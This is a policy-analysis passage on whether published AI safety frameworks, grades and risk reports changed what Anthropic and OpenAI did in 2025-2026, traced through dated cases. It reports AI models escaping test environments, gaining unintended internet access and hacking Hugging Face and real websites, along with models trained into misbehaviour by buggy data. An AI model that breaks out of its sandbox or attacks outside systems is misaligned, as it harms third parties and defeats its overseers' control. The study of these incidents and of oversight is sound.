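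### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, tries to measure safety more directly. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the grades that seven outside experts gave nine companies after reviewing evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators. One stated purpose of the index is to put pressure on companies' reputations, so the change in grades since the previous edition is a crude test of whether this pressure works.

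| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies with two grades, one improved its grade and four got lower ones, so the table contains little sign that publishing poor grades makes companies improve. However, the grades are averages of expert opinion, and a panel could mark a company down because its models had become more powerful while its precautions stayed the same. Reputational pressure might also have prevented a steeper decline.

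The experts did find that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, which explain the change more convincingly than the institute's own grades do. But the same experts complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and that four of the five companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, including the Anthropic pledge described above.

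### Four cases, with dates

The order of events in a particular case can sometimes show why a company acted, which industry-wide scores can't do. If the company acted before anyone expected a rule or report, that rule or report can't have been the cause.

| Case | Rule in place | Event | Publication | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stronger safeguards | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Tests can't show that a new model is below a capability threshold, spring 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Safeguards begin with the model's release that day |
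| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Preparedness Framework, April 2025, enforceable from January 2026 | Release in early February 2026 | System card at release, allegation of a breach within days | OpenAI defends its reading of the framework |
| Anthropic's filter gap | Responsible Scaling Policy, with a duty to publish Risk Reports from February 2026 | Filters miss some traffic from May 2025 to April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Repair in April 2026 |
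| OpenAI's pauses | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Models hack another company in July 2026, and one gains internet access in September | The hack is public by late July | Pauses announced in August and begun in September |

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

The best evidence that a published rule can change what a company does is Anthropic's decision to add protection against biological and chemical weapons when it released Claude Opus 4. Since 2023, its policy had said that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities would need stronger safeguards before release. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that the new model had such abilities, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

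The company did what the rule required, when it was required. No accident had forced it to act, and no law yet required the safeguards. The safeguards also had a drawback, since filters that stop dangerous questions sometimes block legitimate biologists too.

Anthropic might have done much the same without publishing anything. The people who wrote the policy were already worried about these weapons, and a private version could have guided them just as well. Other developers reached similar conclusions around the same time. Wan and colleagues note that multiple companies said they needed safeguards to bring biological risks down to an acceptable level before release. Some of these companies had also published frameworks, so comparing them with Anthropic doesn't isolate the effect of publishing. DeepSeek had no framework and got an F for risk assessment from the Future of Life Institute, but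 a company that cares little about these risks is also less likely to write a framework.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also changed the rule, narrowing the range of insiders against whom its stronger security standard had to protect the model. The change may have been sensible, since few companies can stop a determined employee with high-level access. But although the policy affected the release, Anthropic probably also revised the policy with the release in mind.

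A company's compliance with its published rules is stronger evidence that publication changes its behavior when complying hurts its business. By that standard, the 2025 safeguards are some evidence of an effect, but the company's decision nine months later to abandon its general promise to pause weakens that evidence.

### An alleged breach of California's law

SB 53 made OpenAI's own framework binding in January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within weeks. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity.

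The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this level required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the model's system card. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

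The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already ranked first in public tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the framework and did not find it ambiguous. The law would have let OpenAI clarify the sentence before the release instead of alongside it, which could have avoided the argument.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine or ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December. California sued OpenAI in November, but the state said that case was about cybersecurity incidents from later in the year.

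Publication let outsiders compare the release with a written promise, and they did so within days. But the comparison did not stop or delay the model, because the promise was loose enough that OpenAI could argue it had kept it. A limit on residual risk would have helped only if it came with an agreed way to measure that risk. Without one, the dispute would have been about a probability instead of autonomy.

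### Eleven months without filters

The safeguards that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 included filters that block help with biological weapons, but from the start these filters did not cover the platforms where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers to help train it. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced some 133 million exchanges before the gap closed in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

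Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report, about four months after the repair, so public reaction to the disclosure can't have caused the repair. Anthropic must have known of the problem by April or soon after, and outsiders couldn't have learned of it from the company's earlier publications, because none mentioned it. Internal review is therefore the most likely cause.

This is less certain for two reasons. In the same month, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a separate problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained access to models for purposes outside their work. If the tip made staff examine the platforms more closely, an outsider deserves some of the credit. Anthropic had also promised by then to publish a Risk Report every few months. Staff who expect to describe a failure in public have a reason to fix it first, and the dates don't rule out that motive.

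Anthropic did not find the gap when writing its February Risk Report. It published the report while the filters were still missing this traffic, and later acknowledged that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A careful reader of the report would have been more confident in the filters than the facts justified. In August the company corrected its February rating for this danger from "very low" to "low".

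Anthropic then checked whether anyone had misused the access. It ran one of its models over everything people had typed during the eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

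This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts, but less so about the roughly 378 from the exercises. If four of those had been real attempts disguised as tests, a random sample of 30 would have missed all four about 72% of the time. The review also depended on the first model flagging the right conversations. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, but it now considers other undiscovered problems of this kind more likely.

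Publication added information for people outside the company. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gap. That could reduce risk across the industry, but The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether those companies looked.

The August report describes another costly correction by Anthropic. Mowshowitz recounts that a bug in some training data taught an early version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to misbehave. Fixing the bug mostly solved the problem, but the company still restarted training from an earlier point. No customer, regulator or journalist knew about the bug. Either Anthropic would have restarted training regardless of what it published, or the prospect of writing about the bug later was enough to make it do so.

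### What the report changed inside Anthropic

Choosing a rating for publication at least prompted debate within Anthropic. The company had Mythos 5 review part of the draft with access to internal messages and documents. The published review showed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". A company that published no rating would have had less reason to hold that debate.

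The debate had limited consequences because the policy doesn't require Anthropic to act when a rating rises by one step. The automated review also criticised one section for being more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called this fair and said the point would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but published anyway. Outside review has had similar effects so far. After reviewing the February report's section on automated research, METR expected Anthropic to revise the published version. That revision would correct the text without changing the models.

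The August report disclosed Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic said it had no current plans to release. Anthropic did not say that it was holding the model back because of the danger. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Staff were also using the model heavily for coding and other work, so the decision limited who had access but did not stop its use. Some readers took the decision as evidence of restraint, but an outsider can't count it as a case in which a risk assessment changed what Anthropic did without knowing whether the company would otherwise have released Model 2.

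### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI changed its conduct more visibly than any other developer in 2026, and did so after accidents. In July its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State attorneys general wrote in a letter of 4 August, published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated environment was really isolated. Fifteen states joined the demand for an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

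On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, and Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules. A few days later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November OpenAI described the new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI also widened its internal monitoring after outside testing in 2026.

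The timing suggests that accidents are the main cause of changes in what AI companies do. OpenAI's framework had been public for fifteen months when the company's models attacked Hugging Face, and critics had been asking for stricter controls throughout that time. The first pause came within weeks of the attack.

OpenAI was also under regulatory pressure, so it is hard to say how much it did on its own initiative. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A company in that position would want to be able to show a judge that it had stopped and made changes. The lawsuit came in mid-November, after both pauses, so at most the threat of it could have influenced them.

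OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Mowshowitz writes that the events behind the hack corrupted part of the company's training process. An engineering team might halt contaminated training runs to protect the next product, even if nobody else had suffered.

Competition gave OpenAI a reason not to pause. Anthropic said in August that it was not slowing development broadly, so OpenAI risked losing ground each day it paused. Its decision to pause anyway suggests that the other pressures were strong. But one of the two announced stoppages lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days, which is too short to show that OpenAI would accept a serious competitive loss.

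One of OpenAI's decisions does resemble what its published framework required. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which the framework requires safeguards even during development. In February, by contrast, OpenAI had treated uncertainty about autonomy as compatible with release. Astra was a more dangerous model, which alone could explain the difference. The hack had also happened in between, and OpenAI might have been just as careful with Astra that month if it had never published a framework.

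The framework may matter more in court, because a state can only prove that a company misled people about safety if the company said something about safety. California accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

### When one company's accident changes another

The clearest effect of disclosure in 2026 may have been on a competitor. News of OpenAI's accidents prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Mowshowitz, the review found that Anthropic's models had also had unintended internet access during an evaluation and had hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic had not noticed before.

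Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it then extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions, because the incidents had happened in outside organisations' systems.

The order of events gives stronger evidence here than in the other cases that publication changed what a company did. Anthropic had the evidence in its records but did not look for it until it learned what had happened at OpenAI. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept the hack secret, Anthropic might have gone on missing its own incidents for months. Competition may also have contributed, since a company that presents itself as the careful one has a lot to lose if someone else is first to discover that it has the same problem as a rival.

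One company described a problem specifically enough for the other's engineers to search their own records for it. OpenAI's safety framework and Anthropic's first Risk Report had been public for months without leading either company to find the problem.
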